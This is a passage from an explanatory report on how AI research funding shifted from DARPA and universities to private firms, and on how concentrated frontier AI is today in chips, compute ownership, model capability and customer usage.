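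Applied work rose from 58 to 69 percent of the total. Much of it was Strategic Computing, which DARPA budgeted entirely as applied research. But applied work also grew outside the programme, from 22 percent of the money in 1984 to 46 percent in 1988. The labels are imprecise because officials had political reasons to describe research as useful.

In 1988 DARPA supplied 80 percent of federal money for applied AI but only 42 percent for basic AI, so basic researchers had more alternatives. That year DARPA cut its basic AI funding from $44 million to $36 million. Civilian agencies increased theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the total rose slightly, though individual laboratories may still have lost their grants.

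The commercial side of the boom was more fragile. Companies sold expert systems and Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp programs quickly. MIT researchers started two of the hardware companies. DARPA had encouraged the technology since Heilmeier's time, and Strategic Computing attracted private investors to it.

Cheaper workstations, especially from Sun Microsystems, could run the same software and soon took the Lisp machine companies' market. The National Research Council describes this part of the industry as clearly tied to Strategic Computing, but DARPA's withdrawal does not seem to have been the main cause of its collapse. Dependence on DARPA had encouraged companies to build for a narrow market, which left them vulnerable when a better product arrived.

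Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, as Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The computer manufacturer DEC boasted that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few customers could afford that, and many found they had to hire new experts to use software meant to replace scarce ones.

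DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, after disappointing results and budget cuts, and later shifted its focus to high-performance computing for numerical problems. In 1984, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had described almost exactly this outcome as a worst case that some people called the "AI Winter". In his scenario, researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to keep their funding.

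Haigh regards the slump that followed as the real AI winter and thinks it lasted two decades. The evidence for this slump is better than the evidence for one in the 1970s, but much of it concerns the name "artificial intelligence". Mentions of the term in books fell by more than two-thirds from their peak, and the Turing Award committees honoured no AI researcher between 1995 and 2010. Meanwhile, researchers pursued neural networks and other statistical methods under labels such as machine learning.

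Funding and activity fell much less. Federal AI funding still grew in 1988, after DARPA had given up on the vehicle. In 1995 DARPA spent roughly $60 million on an applied programme in intelligent systems and software, although its budget for basic information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The number of AI-related patents issued in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent office had changed its rules on algorithms. The Lisp machine industry never recovered, but many of the field's methods remained in use in ordinary software.

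### DARPA's retreat from university computing

The next reversal affected computing in general. According to David Patterson, then president of the ACM, DARPA provided 30 percent of federal spending on information technology research and development in 1998 and 6 percent, or $143 million, in 2005. He gave the figures in a press release, *Congress expresses concern on future of computing research funding in US* (2005), on the day the House Science Committee held a hearing on the subject.

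Patterson's account needs some care, because he was not among the four people who answered follow-up questions in the official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.*, and the ACM wanted Congress to spend more. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, gave a different account in written testimony, which the same press release summarises. He put the agency's computer science funding at $583 million in 2004, slightly more than in 2001.

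The two sets of figures cannot be measuring the same thing. If $143 million was 6 percent, the federal total was about $2.4 billion, and $583 million would have been nearly a quarter of it. Patterson probably used a narrower budget category. The fall to 6 percent therefore does not show that DARPA had almost stopped paying for computing.

Tether's own testimony nevertheless confirms that DARPA cut its funding for computer science at universities from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, a drop of 43 percent. The agency's total computer science spending held roughly steady over those years, and by 2004 universities received only about a fifth of it.

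At the hearing, Tether challenged two witnesses, William Wulf of the National Academy of Engineering and Tom Leighton of the internet company Akamai, to name important projects that DARPA had refused. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that they offered no immediate examples, which Tether took as proof that the agency's priorities were sound. The Computing Research Association's *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) disputed that account. Even if the account was accurate, a list of refused projects would leave out the proposals that researchers never wrote.

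Many researchers seem to have applied to NSF instead. Patterson noted that NSF had received 6,500 proposals in information technology, up from 2,000 five years earlier, and had to turn down many good ones. DARPA's cuts cannot explain the whole increase. Several civilian agencies had filled the gap in 1988, but none did this time. The Computing Research Association quoted a warning from one report that the Pentagon's withdrawal had "created a vacuum" in which no part of the government could lead. The Senate Armed Services Committee then asked the Defense Department to review the long-term effects of its strategy for computing research.

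## How did private firms replace governments as the main funders?

By the time DARPA cut its support for university computing in the early 2000s, American companies had been paying for most computer R&D for about 30 years. Government money dominated in 1950 but covered only about 25 percent of this R&D by the mid-1970s and 15 percent, a post-war low, in 1979, according to the National Research Council. The government reduced its support while the computer industry grew quickly. New programmes and President Reagan's military build-up raised the government's share to about 20 percent by 1983.

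These percentages overstate the government's withdrawal from research, because most industrial R&D is development, the work of turning known ideas into products. In the early 1980s, computer companies spent about seven dollars on development for every dollar of research, and only about 2 percent of their R&D was basic research. The government still paid for about 40 percent of computer research.

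By 1979, the federal government had mostly stopped paying makers of office and computing equipment to develop computers, which they could now sell at a profit. Federal funding for these companies' R&D fell from about $490 million in 1975 to $260 million in 1979, though the research part rose from about $125 million in 1976 to $165 million in 1979, roughly in line with inflation.

Universities hardly took part in this shift. From 1973 until at least the late 1990s, federal agencies provided roughly 70 percent of the money for university research in computer science, while companies paid for products. This arrangement suited AI as long as a university budget could cover leading work.

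### Why AT&T and IBM could afford long-term research

A company that pays for basic research usually can't keep all of the benefit, because competitors learn from the results. Suppose a discovery would cost $30 million and be worth $100 million to an industry. A firm with 10 percent of the market might gain $10 million, so it would not fund the research. A firm with 80 percent of the market might gain $80 million, so it would profit even if every competitor copied the discovery.

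AT&T was even safer than this example suggests. It ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly, and regulators let it recover research costs through telephone charges. Subscribers therefore paid for much of Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor. IBM had no such guarantee, but it dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers companies used for their records, and earned high profits from customers who found it hard to switch.

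Even these companies had limited patience with AI. Their dominant positions meant they could afford long-term research, but managers still had to want it. AT&T, like IBM, scaled back its early programme and moved to practical topics such as speech recognition when it became clear that fundamental work might not produce a marketable result for more than a decade.

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. It then had to compete for long-distance customers, who could leave if it charged them too much to cover research. In 1996 it split again, and most of Bell Laboratories went to Lucent, a new equipment company. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 as customers replaced mainframes with cheaper machines, and it cut research spending. The National Research Council roughly estimated that the federal share of computing research rose from 15 percent in the early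 1980s to a third by 1992, partly because companies had restructured and cut back.

One of the groups affected by AT&T's 1996 split worked on neural networks at Bell Laboratories. Yann LeCun and colleagues there had developed networks that could read handwritten numbers, and banks used these networks to process cheques. After the split, LeCun stayed with AT&T, while the cheque-reading business went to NCR, another of the new companies. For the next decade and a half, much of the important work on neural networks came from a few university groups with modest public grants.

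### Deep learning moves into company laboratories

In 2012 one of those groups, at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest called ImageNet by a wide margin. Geoffrey Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They trained theirs on two graphics cards made for video games, which almost any computer science department could have afforded. But deep learning worked better with more data and compute, and the large internet companies had far more of both than universities. Google bought the Toronto team's start-up in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory.

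These companies had a stronger reason to pay for basic research than AT&T and IBM had in the 1950s, because they could use the results almost at once. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers invented it in 2017, and companies soon built it into their models. But companies still had trouble keeping the benefits of their research to themselves. Google published the design, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

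Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift in a 2023 article in *Science*. They used Computing Research Association data on new PhDs' first jobs, counted papers at ten leading conferences, and checked who held the best result on 20 standard AI tests. They also recorded who built the largest models, since size was then a useful proxy for capability.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
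|---|---:|---:|
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 standard tests, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Industry's share of the largest models rose much more than its share of papers. A researcher can write a useful paper about a small experiment, but the largest models need computing capacity that universities don't have. In 2021, industry's ImageNet models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Brookings reports that academic demand for graphics processors in Canada has grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the national computing platform could meet only about 20 percent of it in recent years.

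Companies also recruited professors who would have trained the next generation of researchers. The number of AI researchers leaving faculty jobs at American computer science departments for industry rose eightfold after 2006, faster than the number of research faculty grew.

### The compute divide

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used a database of about 650 notable models. It counted a model as large if the compute used to train it was in the top quarter for models from the same period. Academic laboratories built around 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of industry researchers built around 81 percent in 2022.

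That 81 percent is compatible with the 96 percent that Ahmed and colleagues found for 2021. The top quarter of models by compute is a broader group than the very largest models by size, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted joint projects between companies and universities separately. They also excluded models that were notable only for wide use or deployment in a product, because that criterion would have favoured companies, which have easier access to customers.

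The gap between industry and academia was widest for large models, which now matter most. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) released in 2022, industry laboratories built 16 alone and academic institutions built one alone. The largest language-style model from an academically led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used a national laboratory's supercomputers but took less than 1 percent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

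The hardware gap was smaller in ordinary research papers. In 2021, groups with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other groups. Only about 30 percent of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic teams.

Money explains part of this divide, but Besiroglu and colleagues also point to engineering skill. Running thousands of chips together takes dedicated staff, while a PhD student typically works alone or in a small team. Academics may also choose questions that are cheaper to study because they find them more interesting, so a university's absence from a list of large models doesn't always mean it was unable to build one.

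Many academics adapted by studying models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or examined BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Such work depends on companies continuing to release models, and companies are less open than universities. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, about 81 percent of all-academic teams published their code. The estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower, though the sample is small.

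Thompson's research group at MIT took part in both studies and receives grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, as well as from NSF. Research on industry's influence therefore relies partly on funding from industry, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

More recent data do not show large models returning to universities. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 (91.6 percent) to industry alone. Academia produced one alone and five more with companies. This count covers hand-picked notable models of any size, so its percentage is not directly comparable to the 96 percent for 2021.

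### Universities still publish most papers

Universities have kept their lead in published research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected papers posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review. They used a language model to classify each paper by its authors' employers. In a check of 100 papers, 93 percent of its labels were right.

For 2025 they found 18,335 papers by academic teams, 2,594 by industry teams and 7,441 by mixed teams. They could not classify another 16,462, more than a third of the total, so they inspected a random 50 of these by hand and found that 62 percent were academic and 30 percent mixed. If the rest followed the same pattern, academic teams wrote about 64 percent of the papers, mixed teams 28 percent and industry teams 9 percent. Percentages from a sample of 50 could easily be off by ten points, but academic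 teams would still have written most of the papers. The same calculation for 2021 gives academic teams about 65 percent, so their share hardly changed during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

Maganur and Kejriwal also argue that universities and companies collaborate too little. They compare the number of papers with both academic and company authors to the number expected if authors had teamed up at random. If 80 percent of authors were academics, for example, about 67 percent of five-author papers would be mixed. The actual figure is far below the random baseline in every major subfield. But people usually write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so a field without any divide between universities and industry would also fall below this baseline.

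A broader database used by Stanford HAI shows the same pattern. Academia produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5 percent, excluding authors with unknown employers. Industry contributed 19 of the year's 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and 6 in 2024. One possible reason is that companies now publish less of their best work. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several leading models. Paper counts therefore miss more and more of what companies know.

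The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has also fallen. In the United States and Canada, 77 percent of those with known jobs in academia, government or industry went to industry in 2022, but only 65 percent did in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Industry hired about the same number in both years, 280 and then 288. Most of the additional graduates went into academia, where the number rose from 79 to 145.

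### Why donations were not enough for OpenAI

OpenAI began as an attempt to do leading AI research without a corporate owner. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI says it eventually received only about $130 million in donations, including less than $45 million from Musk.

OpenAI had a lot of money for a research charity, but much less than its main rival, DeepMind, which was backed by Google. In 2017 OpenAI spent about $8 million on cloud computing, roughly a quarter of its expenses, while DeepMind spent about $440 million in total. OpenAI's leaders concluded that year that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and did not believe a nonprofit could raise that much. They also disagreed about who should control a commercial version of OpenAI, and Musk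 left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a company that it controlled but that could sell stakes to investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, nearly eight times everything OpenAI had received from donors, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

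Donations ran short because OpenAI had decided to compete on scale. Its $130 million in donations could have supported a respectable programme of smaller experiments for years. But a donor who gives billions gets nothing back, whereas an investor might make a fortune, and a company can also offer its staff shares. Public money would have been an unlikely substitute, because a single competitive laboratory might have used up the whole federal AI budget. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, about as much as all American federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021, according to figures from Brookings.

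### Public and private spending now

The American government kept funding AI research, but companies became the main funders because their spending grew much faster. Federal funding of $1.5 billion for 2021 was more than twice the $274 million spent in 1988, after adjusting for inflation.

Current federal funding figures depend on what counts as AI. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, separates "Core AI", where AI is the main subject, from projects in other fields that also involve AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a federal progress report covering 2020 to 2024 lists a funding request of $3.1 billion for the two categories combined, including $1.9 billion for Core AI.

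Federal AI funding comes from a wider range of agencies than it did in the 1980s, so researchers who rely on public grants depend less on any one agency. The largest planned budgets for core AI in the 2025 fiscal year were $494 million at NSF, $314 million at DARPA and $309 million at the National Institutes of Health, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. The rest of the Defense Department had $233 million, the Energy Department $187 million and the Agriculture Department $104 million. DARPA's share was therefore less than a fifth, compared with 73 percent of federal AI funding in 1984.

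Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which contrasts this with $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The comparison is not very fair. The first figure is one year of investment in businesses, which spend most of it on data centres, product development and sales. The second covers 12 years and includes purchases as well as research.

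If about 1.1 percent of private investment went to research, it would match the $3.1 billion federal request. The true share is almost certainly higher, although companies rarely publish it. The investment figure also excludes what Google, Microsoft and other large companies spend from their own revenue. Private research spending therefore very probably exceeds federal research spending, but the gap is far smaller than the one between the headline figures.

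The military is spending more on AI again, mainly to buy it. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined federal contracts whose descriptions mentioned AI. Between September 2023 and March 2026, agencies committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value. These figures measure the government's importance as a customer, but they are a poor guide to its support for research.

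Meanwhile, the Trump administration has tried to shrink the civilian agencies that fund university science. In May 2025, after cancelling grants and cutting jobs, it proposed cutting $4.9 billion from NSF, more than half of the agency's budget (Axios, *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies*, 2025). That cut was far deeper than the average, since the administration's whole R&D request for 2026 was $181.4 billion, only 6 percent below the previous year (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, 2026).

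The administration said it would protect AI funding. Its FY2026 budget request maintained support for AI and quantum research at key agencies while cutting other civilian spending, according to GovCIO Media's *President's FY2026 Budget Request Puts Big Bets on Tech*. But AI research groups also depend on funding for mathematics, statistics and graduate fellowships, which is not labeled as AI in budget tables.

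Congress rejected most of the NSF cut. In January 2026 it passed a spending law that gave the agency about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 percent less than the year before. The White House sought cuts again in April 2026, proposing to reduce non-defence R&D by 10 percent while spending $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). Even when Congress refuses such cuts, a laboratory that has lost a grant may have to let its students go before the next budget passes, and companies are the most likely employers to hire them.

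## How concentrated is frontier AI today?

Frontier AI is most concentrated at the start of its supply chain. One company makes the machines that print the newest chips, one foundry manufactures nearly all of those chips, and two companies design the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. Five companies own most of that compute. More than five developers have models near the frontier, and some customers increasingly use models from developers with far less compute.

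Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who buys, owns and uses AI chips. Companies publish little about this, so Epoch AI combines financial filings, analysts' reports, customs records and companies' disclosures about their electricity use.

### Chips and the factories behind them

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so two chips with the same rating may do different amounts of useful work.

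Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia accounted for more than 13 million of them, or about 65 percent. Google owned about another 3.7 million in TPUs, the chips it designs itself, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of almost 4,600, so chip design is at least as concentrated as a market split equally among 2.2 firms.

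Nvidia's share is lower here than in a count of graphics processors alone, which would exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Google's share is also growing. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped from its second to its third fiscal quarter of 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic, which had been renting TPUs, planned to buy a large number of them that year.

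A customer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC, which makes nearly all of both companies' chips. Factories in Taiwan also package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data. A long interruption there would affect almost every developer, whichever chip it uses.

ASML has a monopoly on the most precise lithography machines, so that market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 10,000, the maximum. Memory is less concentrated, with an HHI of at least 3,333 if SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied all of it.

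### Chinese developers and American export rules

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78 percent.

China's share of the chips was larger than its share of computing power, at about 18 percent, because the average chip that reached China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. American export controls, which restrict sales of the most powerful chips to China, are part of the reason.

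Chinese developers can also get compute that is harder to count. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, and $3 billion is small in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Renting chips abroad is probably more important. A Chinese company can legally train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any.

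Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required data centres to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, loses access to this compute completely, it expects to wait a year or more between major releases, about twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

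If the forecast is right, Moonshot depends heavily on foreign chips. Huawei's chips are a partial substitute, so Moonshot could presumably keep working without foreign ones, but more slowly.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total, mainly because of its TPUs. If the other four split the group's remaining 46 percent equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of compute ownership, and unequal shares would make that figure higher.

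Epoch AI uses an informal definition of ownership. It attributes chips to the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold it as collateral. It also attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts the compute that five leading developers use, whoever owns it. The figures cover research, training and inference, which means running finished models for users. The quality of the evidence varies widely between developers.

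OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay of about three months for installation. On that basis, it estimates that this much power could run 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

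The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reasons to understate its competitor's capacity, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, and estimates the total at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

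For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69 percent of them were running. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall.

The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier developer, follows similar steps. Meta also uses a lot of compute to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI describes its guess at how Meta's compute is split between the lab and these other uses as "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has most of its compute in two known data centres in Memphis, so the range of its estimate is much narrower.

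| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of about 16 million worldwide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

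The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 48 percent of the compute the five use but own almost none of it.

Among the five alone, the squared shares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size. The uncertainty makes little difference. With the others at their medians, the index would be about 2,450 if DeepMind were at the top of its range and about 2,220 if it were at the bottom.

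The index falls if the total includes everyone else's compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers used about 38 percent of that, which adds only about 325 points to the index. Even if sixteen other users, each the size of SpaceXAI, accounted for all the rest, the index would be only about 560.

Both calculations are correct. Counting the rest of the world reduces each developer's share to 38 percent of what it was. Because the index squares shares, each developer's contribution to it falls to 15 percent of its earlier value.

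The figure of 2,220 is useful for questions about rivalry among frontier developers, such as how many alternatives a customer would have if one of them closed. It exceeds the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, but so would the index for any group of five developers, because its minimum is 2,000. Adding five more developers, each half the size of SpaceXAI, would lower the index to about 1,500.

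The figure of 325 is better for judging whether a few developers have taken most of the world's compute, and at the end of 2025 they had not. The other 62 percent ran, among other things, the systems that select posts and advertisements at Meta and Google, and probably also served smaller developers and companies running open-weight models. By May 2026, rental prices for graphics processors had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year, which suggests there was little spare capacity for newcomers to rent.

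The world total is uncertain. If chips take six months to enter service instead of three, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were operating. The five developers' share would then be close to half, although the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall somewhat.

### How far apart the best models are

Nobody can add up capability and divide it into shares, so the HHI doesn't help compare models. A better approach is to count the developers close to the best score and measure how long the others take to reach that score.

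Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it at the top. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress.

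The ranking changes quickly. In October 2026, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* compared models' scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 all had 53. Four developers were therefore within five points of each other, including Moonshot, which was not one of the five whose compute Epoch AI estimates. Six weeks later, Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

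Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the strongest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on another Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A developer who wanted an open model but could not use a Chinese one would have been almost three months further behind the frontier.

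Over a longer period, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and eight points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months, so the two figures look inconsistent. This is probably because closed models improve in jumps. When a much better one appears, the gap in points widens at once, while the lag in days grows by only one day each day. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later, but by 3 December Kimi's lag had grown only by the 29 days that had passed.

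The delay is longer on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One likely explanation is that some developers tune their models to do well on familiar tests.

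All these figures compare models that the public can use. The leading laboratories usually have stronger models they have not yet released, so the lag behind their internal models is probably longer.

The gap between American and Chinese models is wider than the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI reports that every model to top its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

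### Which models customers choose

Customers' choices are the hardest part to measure, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers traffic on a service that sells access to models from dozens of developers. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models processed 78 percent of the service's tokens (the short pieces of text that models read or write), up from 31 percent a year earlier. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent there.

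Open models have a smaller share in other data. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that they processed 56 percent of tokens in August on a similar service from the web-hosting company Vercel. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which open models account for 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue.

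The sources agree more closely about prices. Mozilla's percentages imply that a token from a closed model costs about six times as much as one from an open model, and OpenRouter's imply roughly eight to ten times. So the sources differ mainly on how much customers use each kind of model, probably because they cover different customers. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it attracts people who want to compare prices. A company that only wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and those tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

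Token counts also weight software agents heavily, because agents work in many steps and reread their earlier work at each one. In November, agents accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54 percent of spending and 21 percent of requests.

Even a large service handles only a small part of the market. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone. OpenRouter processed about 36 trillion a day across all models in late November. Lambert calls current measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

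Download counts are useful for comparing open models, but they exclude closed models, which nobody can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It found that the combined share of downloads held by Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen steeply since 2022, with independent developers gaining first and Chinese companies more recently. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which used downloads along with other measures, found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Downloads don't show how much a model is used, because someone may download a model and never use it, or use one download to serve a million people.

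Web traffic data covers visits to chatbot websites but misses the use of models built into other companies' products and most of what agents do. A developer with many casual users could have a large share of visits but a small share of revenue.

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as measures for competition law. Companies deploy models in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find. Thomas argues that when such data are lacking, authorities should study competition directly, without first defining a market and calculating each firm's share, and that customer surveys would help. An HHI for customers would be easy to calculate from any one of these sources, but it would mostly describe that source.

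### Could two developers absorb most of the compute?

The five developers' share of the world's compute is likely to rise, because the two leading independent developers have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic was probably growing even faster. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it pay for more compute.

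Epoch AI illustrates how AI compute could become concentrated in two firms. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their use every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five.

The starting point is reasonable because the medians in the table give the two developers 18 percent. The growth rates are much more doubtful. Tripling every year for five years would multiply the world's compute by 243, and quadrupling would multiply the two developers' compute by 1,024. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calls the scenario naïve and does not think growth at this pace can continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

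Small changes in the assumed growth rates also greatly change the projected share. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and the two developers kept quadrupling their compute, they would have about 52 percent of the total after five years. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total slowed to that rate and the two developers kept quadrupling, they would pass 80 percent in three years. If they slowed to the same rate, their share would stay at 20 percent.

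They probably would slow down, because they rent almost all their compute and can't add chips that nobody has made. But they can still take capacity from other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the end-of-2025 figures counted that capacity under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI, the HHI among the five developers would rise from about 2,220 to 2,360, although the chips would still belong to SpaceX.

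## Why do so few firms build frontier models?

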